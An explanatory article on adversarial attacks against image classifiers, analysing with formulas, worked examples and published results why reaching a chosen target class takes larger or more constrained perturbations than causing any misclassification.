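# Why targeted adversarial attacks are harder than untargeted ones under tight perturbation constraints

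## What each attack must achieve and what makes a constraint tight

An adversarial attack on an image classifier deliberately changes an image so that the classifier gives it the wrong class. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) traces the subject to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered a picture of a dog too slightly for a person to notice and a neural network labelled the result an ostrich. An **untargeted attack** succeeds if the classifier outputs any class other than the one it gave the unaltered image. A **targeted attack** succeeds only if the classifier outputs the one class the attacker has chosen. Targeted attacks need larger changes and succeed less often, according to *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), which attributes this to the limited space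 into which the attacker can steer the image.

### From pixels to a class

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, with one number per pixel for a greyscale image and three for a colour image. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale each number to between 0 and 1. One of the networks they attacked, Inception v3, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, so each image is a list of 268,203 numbers.

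From this list the network computes a raw score, called a **logit**, for each class. The softmax function finally turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. It preserves their order, so the class with the highest logit is the output. Below, Zᵢ(x) is the logit of class i on image x.

This gives every possible image exactly one class, so the classifier divides the space of all images into **decision regions**, one for each class. An attack moves an image from its original region into another.

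### One search, two goals

Let s be the source class (the class of the unaltered image x, assumed correct) and t the target class. Let δ be a change to the image. The **allowed set** contains all the changes the attacker may make. Both attacks search this same set, for different things:

- untargeted: a change δ such that Zᵢ(x + δ) > Zₛ(x + δ) for at least one class i other than s;
- targeted: a change δ such that Zₜ(x + δ) > Zᵢ(x + δ) for every class i other than t.

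In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) write targeted and untargeted attacks as a single problem in which only the set of accepted labels differs. A targeted attack accepts one label, and an untargeted attack accepts any label except the source.

Suppose a classifier with four classes gives a photograph the logits cat 9, dog 7, fox 4 and truck 1. After an attack aimed at truck, the logits are cat 6, dog 8, fox 5 and truck 3. The truck logit has tripled and the cat logit has dropped by a third, but the classifier now outputs dog. This would count as a successful untargeted attack, because at least one other logit exceeds cat's, but it fails as a targeted attack because truck's logit does not exceed every other.

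An image that lands in the target's region has left the source's region, so every targeted success is also an untargeted success. If the search is ideal, meaning that it always finds a successful change when the allowed set contains one, then the untargeted attack succeeds on every image where the targeted attack does. The targeted success rate therefore cannot exceed the untargeted rate on any collection of images. This holds for any classifier and any shape of allowed set, provided both attacks have the same images and the same allowed set.

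It also doesn't show how large the gap is or why it exists. With only two classes there is no gap, since the one wrong class is the only possible target. There is also no gap when the allowed set is large enough to put every class within reach. At the other extreme, an image may have only one reachable wrong class out of 999. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, scored the same altered images for both untargeted and targeted success. In one test, a one-step attack aimed at semantically distant classes, 88% of the images changed class and 2% reached the target.

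Real attacks search imperfectly, so on a single image a targeted attack can succeed where an untargeted one fails. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks described in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), looks for any misclassification, partly by running targeted attacks on the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows two images on which all of AutoAttack's untargeted and targeted attacks fail, but a targeted attack on a lower-ranked class succeeds (the 18th class for one image and the 52nd for the other). Both results also count as untargeted successes, which the untargeted search missed.

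Papers differ on which attack they call "stronger". Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" because a targeted success achieves more. *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021) calls targeted attacks weaker because they reduce a classifier's accuracy less. These statements are compatible, because the first ranks the goals by difficulty and the second ranks the attacks by the damage they do. Akhtar and colleagues remark, more confusingly, that an untargeted attack can count as a targeted one with a randomly chosen label. But if an image aimed at a random class ends up in a third class, the targeted attack has failed, whereas an untargeted attack would have succeeded.

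### Limits on size

Most research limits the size of the change, as measured by a norm, which is a rule that turns a list of pixel changes into one number. The largest value allowed is the **budget**. Three norms are widely used. The table applies each to two changes to a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels. The first change turns one pixel from black to white, and the second brightens all 10,000 pixels by 0.01.

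| Norm | What it measures | One pixel, black to white | All 10,000 pixels, 0.01 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₀ | number of pixels changed | 1 | 10,000 |
| L₂ | square root of the sum of the squared changes | 1 | 1 |
| L∞ | largest change to any pixel | 1 | 0.01 |

The two changes are the same size in the L₂ norm. An L∞ budget of 0.01 permits only the second, while an L₀ budget of one pixel permits only the first. Neither budget allows every change the other does, so a success rate measured under one can't be used to predict the rate under the other.

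Some published success rates are measured without a perturbation budget. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest change that works and count a success however large that change is. A rate of 100% in their tables therefore means that the attack always succeeded, and the difference between an easy and a hard target appears in the size of the change. A rate under a fixed budget measures how often the attack can reach its goal within that budget.

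### Limits on shape

An attacker with a marker pen faces a different kind of limit. The pen can turn white paper black, the largest change a pixel can undergo, but it can only make strokes. For example, the line-drawing attack in *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples* (Khachaturov, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses only straight black lines of fixed thickness, so the attacker chooses four numbers per line, the coordinates of its two ends. With ten lines, the attacker chooses 40 numbers.

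An attack's **degrees of freedom** are the values the attacker can set independently. An attack that may adjust every value of an Inception v3 image has 268,203 of them, even if each value may change only by a tiny amount. A full-colour sticker of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500, plus two for its position, and all of them affect only one patch of the picture.

The one-pixel attack of Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, has five degrees of freedom, which is close to the minimum: two coordinates for the pixel and three values for its new colour. Formally, the constraint is a limit on size, an L₀ budget of one, but the pixel may take any colour, so in practice it limits the perturbation's shape. Su and colleagues describe the search as cutting through the space of images along very thin slices. For an image of three greyscale pixels, that space is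 three-dimensional and the image is a point in it. Changing one pixel can only move the point along one of the three straight lines that cross there, so the attack cannot reach points off those lines, even nearby ones.

A constraint can therefore be very tight even when it allows a large, visible change, as counting the possible results shows. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, have 32 by 32 colour pixels, which gives 3,072 values with 256 possible levels each. An attack that changes one pixel can turn a given image into about 17 billion different images (1,024 positions times some 16.8 million colours). An attack that can move every value up or down by one level, which nobody would see, can produce up to 3 to the power 3,072 images, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

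Akhtar and colleagues point out that the standard formula for attacks, with its norm budget, does not account for a visible patch added to a picture. They offer a broader condition, which is that people must still accept the altered image as showing what the original showed, as they readily would for a stop sign with some graffiti on it.

Degrees of freedom are only a rough measure of tightness, since they don't measure how strongly each number affects the logits. Five numbers that control a sensitive pixel may change the logits more than fifty that control an empty corner of the image. Still, the count distinguishes many tiny adjustments in any combination from a few large ones of a fixed kind, though both tend to be called "small".

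### How the attacker picks the target

Fixing the images, the classifier and the allowed perturbations is enough to define an untargeted success rate. A targeted success rate also requires choosing the targets, and there may be many candidates. ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs used in much of this research, usually has 1,000 classes, which leaves 999 possible targets for each image.

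Researchers use several rules:

- *Random.* Draw the target uniformly from the wrong classes. Carlini and Wagner call this the average case.
- *Most likely wrong class.* Take the class with the second-highest logit on the unaltered image.
- *Least likely class.* Take the class with the lowest logit. As *Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains, the motive was to make errors matter: with many similar classes, an untargeted attack may do no more than swap one breed of dog for another.
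- *Every class in turn.* Attack all the wrong classes, then report the easiest, the hardest or the average. On ImageNet this is expensive, and Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 of the classes instead.

A fifth rule chooses the target by meaning, using **WordNet**, a database that arranges English words in a tree-like hierarchy from general to specific. Two breeds of dog are close together in the hierarchy, while a dog and a lorry share only very general ancestors. Filus and Cruz-Duarte score each pair of classes by their positions in the hierarchy and choose the most or least similar class as the target. The hierarchy distinguishes nearby classes more finely than distant ones. Many distant classes tie as least similar, so which one becomes the target depends partly on the sort order.

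The rule for choosing target classes can change the targeted success rate even when the classifier and the allowed set stay the same. Suppose that for every image in a ten-class test, exactly two of the nine wrong classes can be reached within the allowed set, and that the search is ideal, meaning it succeeds whenever success is possible. Random targets then give a targeted rate of two in nine, or 22%. Reporting the easiest class for each image gives 100%, the same as the untargeted rate, and reporting the hardest gives 0%. With an ideal search, the easiest-class rate always equals the untargeted rate. Su and colleagues rely on this when they count an untargeted success wherever at least one of nine targeted attacks worked. They also ran a direct untargeted search on one set of CIFAR-10 images. The rates from counting and from direct search were 22.67% and 22.60% on one network, 32.00% and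 35.20% on a second, and 30.33% and 31.40% on a third, which is fairly close given that the number of images differed.

Measured success rates can differ nearly as much as in the invented case. Carlini and Wagner tested the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It succeeded on 100% of them untargeted, 2% with random targets and none with the least likely class as the target. The same method in many small steps succeeded on 100%, 99% and 98%, respectively. Filus and Cruz-Duarte found a similar split. Against one network, Carlini and Wagner's own attack reached 30% of the most similar targets in WordNet and 4% of the least similar, whereas projected gradient descent, another method of many small steps, reached practically all of both. The choice of target therefore matters most when the attack is already performing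 poorly. When the attack performs well, the target can instead affect how much effort it takes. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports success rates of 100% for both the most likely wrong class and random classes, and 97% for the least likely class, but the average number of attempts per image rose from 1.02 to 1.64 and then 2.20.

Some classes are hard to target from almost any starting class. When *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used the same attack to target different classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, it succeeded 95.3% of the time for bicycle and 14.6% for road against the same network. The paper attributes this to classes such as road depending on colours and other broad features that are hard for an attack to imitate. Difficulty also depends on the image's original class. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*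 (2021) observes that a cat is easier to pass off as a dog than as an aeroplane, and warns that choosing targets at random therefore makes results fluctuate. In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018), a study of handwritten digits, getting a 1 classified as a 0 worked in 0.1% of cases, while getting it classified as an 8 or a 2 was far easier.

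## The distance to a chosen class and to the nearest class

An image lies at different distances from the decision regions of other classes. An untargeted attack has to reach only the nearest region, while a targeted attack has to reach its target's region, however far away that is. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the distance to each class's boundary.

### The formula for a linear classifier

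A linear classifier computes a logit for each class k by multiplying every pixel value by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant. Each class has its own weights and constant, so its logit is Zₖ(x) = wₖ · x + bₖ, where x is the list of pixel values, wₖ is the list of weights and bₖ is the constant. The boundary between the source class s and class k is the set of images for which the two logits are equal.

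On the unaltered image the source class leads class k by Zₛ(x) − Zₖ(x). A change δ reduces this lead by (wₖ − wₛ) · δ, and to reach the boundary the reduction must equal the whole lead. Among all changes of a given L₂ size, the one that points in the same direction as wₖ − wₛ reduces the lead most. Its effect is its own size times ‖wₖ − wₛ‖, the L₂ length of the difference between the two lists of weights. The smallest change that reaches the boundary therefore has size

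dₖ = (Zₛ(x) − Zₖ(x)) / ‖wₛ − wₖ‖.

The numerator is the gap between the source class's logit and class k's, and the denominator is how fast the attacker can close that gap. A class with a low logit can therefore be closer than one with a higher logit if its weights differ more from those of the source class.

An untargeted attack succeeds once any wrong class's logit exceeds the source class's, so the untargeted distance is the smallest dₖ over all wrong classes. (The change must be slightly larger than this to cross the boundary.) The targeted distance is at least dₜ, the value for the target class, and it can be greater because the target's logit must also exceed every other wrong class's. The formula ignores the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1, which can only increase these distances.

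### An example with three wrong classes

Suppose the source class has a logit of 10 and weights of zero, so its logit never changes. The weights of three wrong classes, A, B and C, are mutually orthogonal, so moving the image in the direction of one class's weights doesn't change the logits of the other two.

| Class | Logit | Source's lead | Length of weights | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
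| B | 4 | 6 | 6 | 1.0 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 6 | 1.5 |

With an L₂ budget of 0.7, an untargeted attack on this image can succeed by moving towards A, while a targeted attack can succeed only if A is its target, out of three possible targets. Both attacks fail with a budget of 0.4, and both succeed with 1.6 whatever the target, so their success differs only for budgets in between.

In this example the targeted distances equal the values in the table. A change of 1.0 towards B raises B's logit to 10 and leaves A's at 8, so A doesn't affect the distance to B. Suppose instead that A's weights had the same length but a different direction, so that each unit of movement towards B also raised A's logit by 3. The same change of 1.0 would still bring B's logit to 10, equal to the source class's, but A's would be 11 and the classifier would output A. B would overtake A in this direction only after a change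 of 1.33. The best direction would turn slightly away from A and require a change of about 1.07. The untargeted distance would still be 0.5.

Some target classes are unreachable at any perturbation budget. Suppose the original example also had a class D whose logit was always one less than the average of A's and B's. The larger of A's and B's logits would always exceed D's, so the model would never classify an image as D. The formula would still give D a distance of about 1.4, because it measures only how far the image is from the boundary where D's logit equals the source class's.

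### Why more classes help only the untargeted attack

If a new class at a distance of 0.3 joins A, B and C, the untargeted distance falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The distance to B stays at 1.0, or grows if the new class lies in the way. As long as the existing weights stay the same, an extra class can never bring a fixed target closer. (Training a new classifier with more classes would change all the weights, so in practice the comparison is less clean.)

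If the distances to the wrong classes were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a random target would be 0.5 away on average. The nearest of nine wrong classes would average 0.1 away, and the nearest of 999 only 0.001. The ratio of targeted to untargeted distance would therefore rise from 5 with 10 classes to 500 with 1,000. The measured ratios below are far smaller, so real distances must be much closer together than this calculation assumes.

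### From linear classifiers to neural networks

A neural network's logits don't change linearly with the pixels, so there are no fixed weights to put into the formula. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) replaced the weights with gradients, which measure how fast each logit changes with each pixel at the current image. Their untargeted attack, also called DeepFool, treats the network as linear around that image, uses the formula to find the nearest boundary and moves the image there. Because the network isn't linear, the image usually hasn't changed class yet, so the attack recomputes the gradients and repeats the step until it has. The nearest class can differ from one step to the next. At the end, the attack enlarges the total change by 2% to push the image over the boundary. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's changes averaged 0.19% of the size of the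 image, against 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also adapted the formula to other norms by changing the denominator. For an L∞ budget, it becomes the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. This can change which class is nearest. Suppose A's weights in the example are all on one pixel, while B's are spread evenly over 100 other pixels, at 0.6 each. The L₂ distances are still 0.5 and 1.0. A's L∞ distance is also 0.5, but B's is only 0.1, because changing each of the 100 pixels by 0.1 is enough to reach B.

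The evidence that the linear picture fits real networks is mixed. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its altered version, with a correlation above 0.9 on 1,000 images from each of two test sets. However, the logit's gradient can differ away from that line, and DeepFool needs the gradient to point in the right direction at each step.

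Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that DeepFool may not find the smallest change, and Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) tested how close it comes in *SuperDeepFool*. The smallest change must end exactly on the boundary and meet it at a right angle. The researchers could shrink DeepFool's changes by about a tenth and still fool the network, so the attack overshoots the boundary slightly. The angle was a bigger problem. DeepFool scored 0.89 on LeNet, a small network, but 0.14 and 0.21 on two larger ones, where 1 means a right angle. Adding a step that turns the change towards the right angle reduced its median L₂ size on an ImageNet network from 0.31 to 0.09.

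An error of this size can hide the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks. In Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet tests, their own attack needed an average L₂ change of 0.96 to reach a random target class, but only 0.32, a third of that distance, to reach any wrong class. DeepFool needed 0.91 to reach any wrong class, so using its result as the untargeted distance would make the gap look very small.

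An attack can find a change that works but can't prove that no smaller one exists, so every measured distance is an upper bound on the true one, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers*. To tighten the untargeted bound, they also aimed searches at the nine most likely wrong classes, much as AutoAttack does, and accepted any misclassification. A selection procedure then divided 12,000 passes through the network among the searches that reduced the bound most efficiently. It gave the aimed searches 5,200 passes under the L₀ norm and 4,700 under L₂, but only 100 under L∞ and none under L₁, which adds up the absolute changes. So under L₀ and L₂, aiming a search at a particular class can find a smaller untargeted change than searching without a target.

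Making DeepFool a targeted attack requires little more than removing its search for the nearest boundary. *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation* (Labib, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) applies the DeepFool formula to the target class alone and repeats until the network outputs that class. Each step takes less computation because the attack no longer needs a gradient for every class, but the total change to the image is usually larger. In the paper's example, DeepFool changed an image of a goose by 0.23% to have it classified as an albatross, while the targeted version changed it by 1.57% to have it classified as a mongoose. These figures are not directly comparable, because DeepFool stopped with albatross barely ahead of goose (48.57% to 48.51%), while the targeted attack also had to meet a minimum confidence and finished at 95.10% for mongoose.

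### How much further the harder targets are

Carlini and Wagner measured how much an image must change to reach easy and hard targets, using the same family of attacks under each norm. They describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient, though often less accurate, way of targeting every class in turn and keeping the closest result. The table gives the average size of the changes they needed on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The last column is the average for random targets divided by the average for the easiest class.

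| Norm | Images | Easiest class | Random target | Hardest class | Random ÷ easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L₀ (pixels) | MNIST | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 1.9 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 | 2.2 |
| | ImageNet | 48 | 410 | 5,200 | 8.5 |
| L₂ | MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.3 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.9 |
| | ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 3.0 |
| L∞ | MNIST | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.2 |
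| | CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 1.4 |
| | ImageNet | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 1.5 |

For ImageNet, the hardest-class column gives the least likely class, and the easiest-class column is labelled "untargeted" in the original.

The ratio is largest on ImageNet under every norm, which fits the argument that more classes bring the nearest one closer. But ImageNet also has larger images and a different network, so the larger ratio can't be attributed to the number of classes alone.

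The choice of norm matters at least as much. On ImageNet, an attacker who can change every pixel slightly needs a budget 1.5 times as large for a random target as for the easiest class. An attacker who must change as few pixels as possible needs to change 8.5 times as many for a random target, and over 100 times as many for the least likely class. Some of this difference comes from how the norms scale. When all the altered pixels change by about the same amount, the L₂ size grows with the square root of their number, and the square root of 8.5 is 2.9, close to the L₂ ratio of 3.0. But if the attacker can change only a fixed number of pixels, the number required still determines whether the attack is possible.

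Two details of the method bias the ratios in opposite directions. The CIFAR-10 network classified only 80% of images correctly, and an image it already misclassified counts as needing no change in the easiest case. Removing those zeros would lower the CIFAR-10 ratio under L₂ from 1.9 to roughly 1.6. On ImageNet, the sample of 100 classes would usually leave out the nearest one, so estimating the easiest case from it would make the gap look smaller than it is.

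### The same photographs at four resolutions

MNIST and ImageNet differ in subject, number of classes and image size. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) varied only the size, shrinking the same images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels square and training separate networks at each resolution. Their three datasets were VegSeed (photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed), Food-30 (30 kinds of dish) and ResynthDB (synthetic images, where the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one).

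For each collection and resolution, the researchers trained 16 networks, one for each combination of four designs and four treatments: ordinary training, training on attacked images, and two ways of cleaning an image before classifying it. They attacked these networks using projected gradient descent, with a budget too high to have any effect, and stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded. They recorded the **mean squared error**, the average squared change in pixel value, at which 90% of attacks had succeeded. At each resolution, they then ran targeted attacks on the network that had best withstood untargeted ones, using every class in turn as the target.

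The table shows the targeted attack's mean squared error divided by the untargeted attack's, for the average over target classes and for the hardest class. The L₂ size of a change is the square root of the product of its mean squared error and the number of pixel values. The number of pixel values is the same for both attacks at a given resolution, so the square root of each ratio, given in brackets, compares the L₂ sizes.

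| Images | Target | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | average | 3.82 (1.95) | 3.32 (1.82) | 2.17 (1.47) | 2.25 (1.50) |
| | hardest | 6.25 (2.50) | 4.50 (2.12) | 2.97 (1.72) | 3.15 (1.77) |
| Food-30 | average | 3.56 (1.89) | 3.17 (1.78) | 2.92 (1.71) | 2.63 (1.62) |
| | hardest | 5.46 (2.34) | 5.00 (2.24) | 4.15 (2.04) | 4.41 (2.10) |
| ResynthDB | average | 3.46 (1.86) | 2.27 (1.51) | 2.52 (1.59) | 3.90 (1.97) |
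| | hardest | 6.46 (2.54) | 3.41 (1.85) | 3.71 (1.93) | 6.48 (2.55) |

When every pixel may change, reaching an average target class takes an L₂ change 1.5 to 2 times as large as reaching the nearest wrong class. This modest gap differs little between the lowest-resolution datasets, even though one has three times as many classes as another.

The evidence that the gap narrows as images grow is weaker. The ratio of targeted to untargeted distance falls on VegSeed and Food-30, but on ResynthDB it ends above where it started. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute the irregular results to the very small changes involved, which make the ratios sensitive to numerical error. Another possible cause is that the network changed along with the image size. On ResynthDB, three different designs were the most robust in turn. The last was built on CLIP, a pretrained model that shrinks every picture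 to 224 pixels square, so the network wasn't working on larger inputs at 400 pixels. On VegSeed, the design changed after the lowest resolution. Food-30 is the cleanest comparison because the same design was the most robust throughout, and there the L₂ ratio for an average target fell from 1.89 to 1.62.

The extra change that a targeted attack needs can grow in L₂ size even as the ratio falls. Converted into L₂ sizes, the untargeted change on Food-30 grew from about 2.0 at the lowest resolution to 5.2 at the highest, and the targeted change grew from 3.7 to 8.5. The difference between them nearly doubled, from 1.7 to 3.2, but the ratio fell because the untargeted change grew by a larger factor. Mean squared error doesn't show this growth because it averages over many more pixels at the higher resolution, though it may be the better guide to how visible a change is.

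The researchers also tuned the two attacks differently. They adjusted the step size for the untargeted attack to find the smallest successful change, but fixed it at 0.01 for the targeted attack. A poorly chosen step would overstate the change a targeted attack needs, and so the gap between the two attacks. If the step is an L₂ length, as is usual for this attack, the final step can overshoot by at most 0.01, which is tiny compared with changes of about 1 or more. But a fixed step could also lead the search along a longer route. An untargeted search that misses the nearest class would instead understate the gap. The published figures don't show which error is larger.

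### A theorem about high dimensions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove that the relative extra distance to a chosen class vanishes as the number of pixel values, n, grows. Their theorem treats images as points in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and relies on a property of volume called concentration of measure. If a region fills at least half of the cube, at most a fraction e^(−πε²) of the cube lies further than ε from that region, whatever the dimension. That is about 4% for a distance of 1 and less than 0.001% for a distance of 2, while two random points in the cube of all 400 × 400 pixel colour images are about 280 apart.

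A target's decision region may fill much less than half of the cube. If it fills at least a share V₀, the same bound applies after an extra distance ε₀, which is slightly more than √(ln(1/V₀)/π). For a region that fills 5% of the cube, ε₀ is about 0.98. So if a budget of ε is enough to leave the source region from almost anywhere, ε + ε₀ is enough to reach the target.

The extra distance doesn't depend on n, so it shrinks toward zero relative to the untargeted budget as n grows. A mean squared error of 0.0001 corresponds to an L₂ budget of 1.11 at 64 × 64 pixels and 6.93 at 400 × 400. Adding 0.98 makes the targeted budget 1.88 times the untargeted one at the lower resolution, but only 1.14 times at the higher.

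These budgets are sufficient, but they are not the smallest that work. Suppose an image is 0.1 from the nearest wrong class and 1.0 from its target. A budget of 6.93 is still enough for the untargeted attack and 7.91 for the targeted one. These budgets differ by 14%, while the actual distances differ by a factor of ten. The theorem does not show that smaller budgets fail, so it does not establish the size of the gap.

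The theorem also assumes that every decision region keeps at least the share V₀ of the cube as n grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier with a fixed number of classes must give each a reasonable portion of the space. But accuracy constrains the classifier only on realistic images, which make up a tiny part of the cube. Most of the rest looks like noise, and a classifier could assign nearly all of it to one class and still be accurate on photographs. With 15 classes, the average share is one in 15, but the smallest could be far lower.

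A more serious difficulty is that the theorem's guarantee covers almost all of the cube's volume but may not apply to real images, which could be concentrated in the tiny remainder. To rule this out, the proof needs a limit on how densely each class can be packed, and that limit must not grow too quickly with n. The researchers' own measurements suggest that it does. They enclosed each class in a box and estimated that the box's volume shrinks at least exponentially as n grows. For VegSeed at 96 pixels square, the average figures imply a box with a volume of around e^(−80,000). At that density, the guaranteed probability of success is below zero, and so meaningless, unless the mean squared error exceeds about 0.93, on a scale where turning an entirely black image white gives an error of 1.

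The researchers estimated these volumes at low resolutions, using many artificially varied copies of each picture. The estimates are so extreme that moderate errors in them would not make the guarantee useful. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that the equivalent bound for untargeted attacks is meaningless for their data, and the targeted bound contains the same density term. They leave open whether high-dimensional geometry, the arrangement of real images or the design of the networks explains what they measured.

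Finally, the theorem assumes an attacker who can change every pixel in any combination. It guarantees a point in the target region within the budget, but reaching that point may require changing all n values. If the attacker can only draw lines or recolour one pixel, even a target at distance 1.0 in the example with A, B and C could be out of reach.

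## How a restricted shape limits which classes can be reached

The simplest model of a limit on shape is a **subspace**. The attacker has m fixed patterns of pixel changes and may add any amount of each to the image, positive or negative. With one pattern, the attacker can move the image along a straight line through its starting point. With two, the attacker can move it anywhere on a plane. With d patterns, where d (without a subscript) is the number of values in the image, the attacker can make any change. The model exactly describes an attacker who can alter only m particular pixel values, but it only approximates one who uses a pen or a sticker.

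### Distances inside a subspace

In the distance formula for a linear classifier, the denominator is the length of the weight difference wₛ − wₖ. Inside a subspace, only part of that difference helps the attacker: its **projection** onto the subspace. If the attacker can alter only certain pixel values, the projection keeps the weights on those values and replaces the rest with zeros. Writing P for the projection, the distance becomes

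dₖ = (Zₛ(x) − Zₖ(x)) / ‖P(wₛ − wₖ)‖.

The source's lead is the same as before, but the attacker closes it more slowly. If the projection has zero length, no permitted change affects the lead, so the attacker cannot reach the boundary at any budget.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how much larger a perturbation must be when it is confined to a random subspace. The squared length of wₛ − wₖ is a sum over d values, and a random m of them contribute m/d of that sum on average. Using only those m values therefore multiplies the length by about √(m/d) and the required L₂ distance by about √(d/m). An attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change about ten times as large. For a single random direction in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, which has 150,528 values, the factor is about 388.

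Their theorem also bounds how much the untargeted distance can differ from this estimate. For a linear classifier with ten classes, the distance is between 0.86 and 1.19 times the estimate with 90% probability when m is 250. When m is 5, the bounds widen to 0.44 and 4.9 times, so the estimate is of little use for any one subspace that small.

The estimate also held for neural networks. Fawzi and colleagues took 1,000 images for each of four networks, drew a new random subspace for each image and searched within it for the smallest change that altered the class. When the subspace had a hundredth of the full space's dimensions, the average change was between 10.4 and 11 times as large as in the full space, compared with a prediction of 10. The results varied more when m was smaller. On MNIST, where m was about eight, the standard deviation was a third of the predicted value, but on ImageNet,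 where m was about 1,500, it was at most 8%.

Another test used about 660 patterns, which were copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in different sizes and positions. A mixture of these patterns, too faint to see, made a network label an image a pineapple. Although the patterns weren't random, the √(d/m) rule gives a factor of only 15 for that many, which is consistent with an invisible change.

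### Success rates in random subspaces

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) measured how often attacks succeed when the perturbation is confined to a subspace and kept within a fixed budget. They tested a small network on MNIST, a larger one on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet. For each image, they picked a random set of pixel values, ran 16 steps of projected gradient descent on those values alone and checked whether the network's answer was wrong. They repeated this for many combinations of budget and subspace size.

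Success fell as the subspace shrank, but markedly only when the attacker had less than about 10% of the dimensions. The curves of success against budget had nearly the same shape for every subspace size, and they lined up once the researchers multiplied the budget ε by (m/d)^(1/q). For an L₂ budget, q is 2, which gives the square root that Fawzi and colleagues found. For an L∞ budget, q is 1, so an attacker with half as many dimensions needs twice the budget.

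The linear formula explains the difference. Under L∞, the best attack changes every permitted value by the full budget, and its effect is proportional to the number of permitted values. Under L₂, an attacker with fewer values can change each of them by more, which makes up for part of the loss. The rule fails for L₁ budgets, where the best linear attack puts the whole budget on the most sensitive permitted value, so its effect depends on whether the random set includes a very sensitive one.

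Success depends on both the budget and the subspace size, so the 10% figure isn't a natural threshold. A common L∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. Applied to a tenth of the values, this is equivalent to 0.003 on the whole image. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 0.004 on average to reach the easiest class on ImageNet, so a fall in success at around 10% is roughly what we would expect with a budget of 8/255, although they attacked a different network.

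Two features of these experiments affect what they show about real attacks. Godfrey and colleagues counted images that the network already misclassified as successes, so the ImageNet network, with an accuracy of 73%, has a "success rate" of about 27% before any attack. They also chose subspaces at random, whereas most attackers choose them carefully. For example, *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) allowed only patterns that vary slowly across the image. Carlini and Wagner's attack found changes in this subspace that were close to the smallest possible, so slow patterns contain far more of the useful directions than a random subspace of the same size would. The success rate still dropped when Guo and colleagues kept very few of these patterns.

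### When the restriction widens the gap

Both the √(d/m) result and the tests by Godfrey and colleagues concern untargeted attacks. If a restriction multiplied the distance to every class by the same factor, the ratio of targeted to untargeted distance would stay the same. In the example with classes A, B and C at distances of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, an attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions would face distances of 5, 10 and 15, so B would still be twice as far as A.

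Even then, targeted and untargeted attacks could have different success rates at a fixed budget. If targeted attacks follow the same scaling rule, Carlini and Wagner's average L∞ changes on ImageNet imply that an attacker with a budget of 8/255 must be able to change about 13% of the pixel values to reach the easiest class, 19% for a random target and 32% for the least likely class. An attacker who can change 15% of the values would usually fail to reach a chosen target, though an untargeted attack would usually succeed.

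When m is small, the factor also differs from class to class. If m is much smaller than d, the projected length of a fixed weight difference varies between random subspaces by roughly 1/√(2m) of its average, which is 4% for m = 250, 10% for m = 50 and 32% for m = 5. Some classes therefore keep much more of their weight difference than others within the same small subspace. An untargeted attack can use whichever class is easiest to reach in that subspace, while a targeted attack is limited by how much of its target's weight difference remains.

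Suppose all the wrong classes are equally far in the full space, so there is no gap, and their weight differences are mutually orthogonal. For a random subspace, the table gives the median distance to one particular class divided by the median distance to the nearest class.

| Dimensions (m) | 9 wrong classes | 999 wrong classes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 5.0 |

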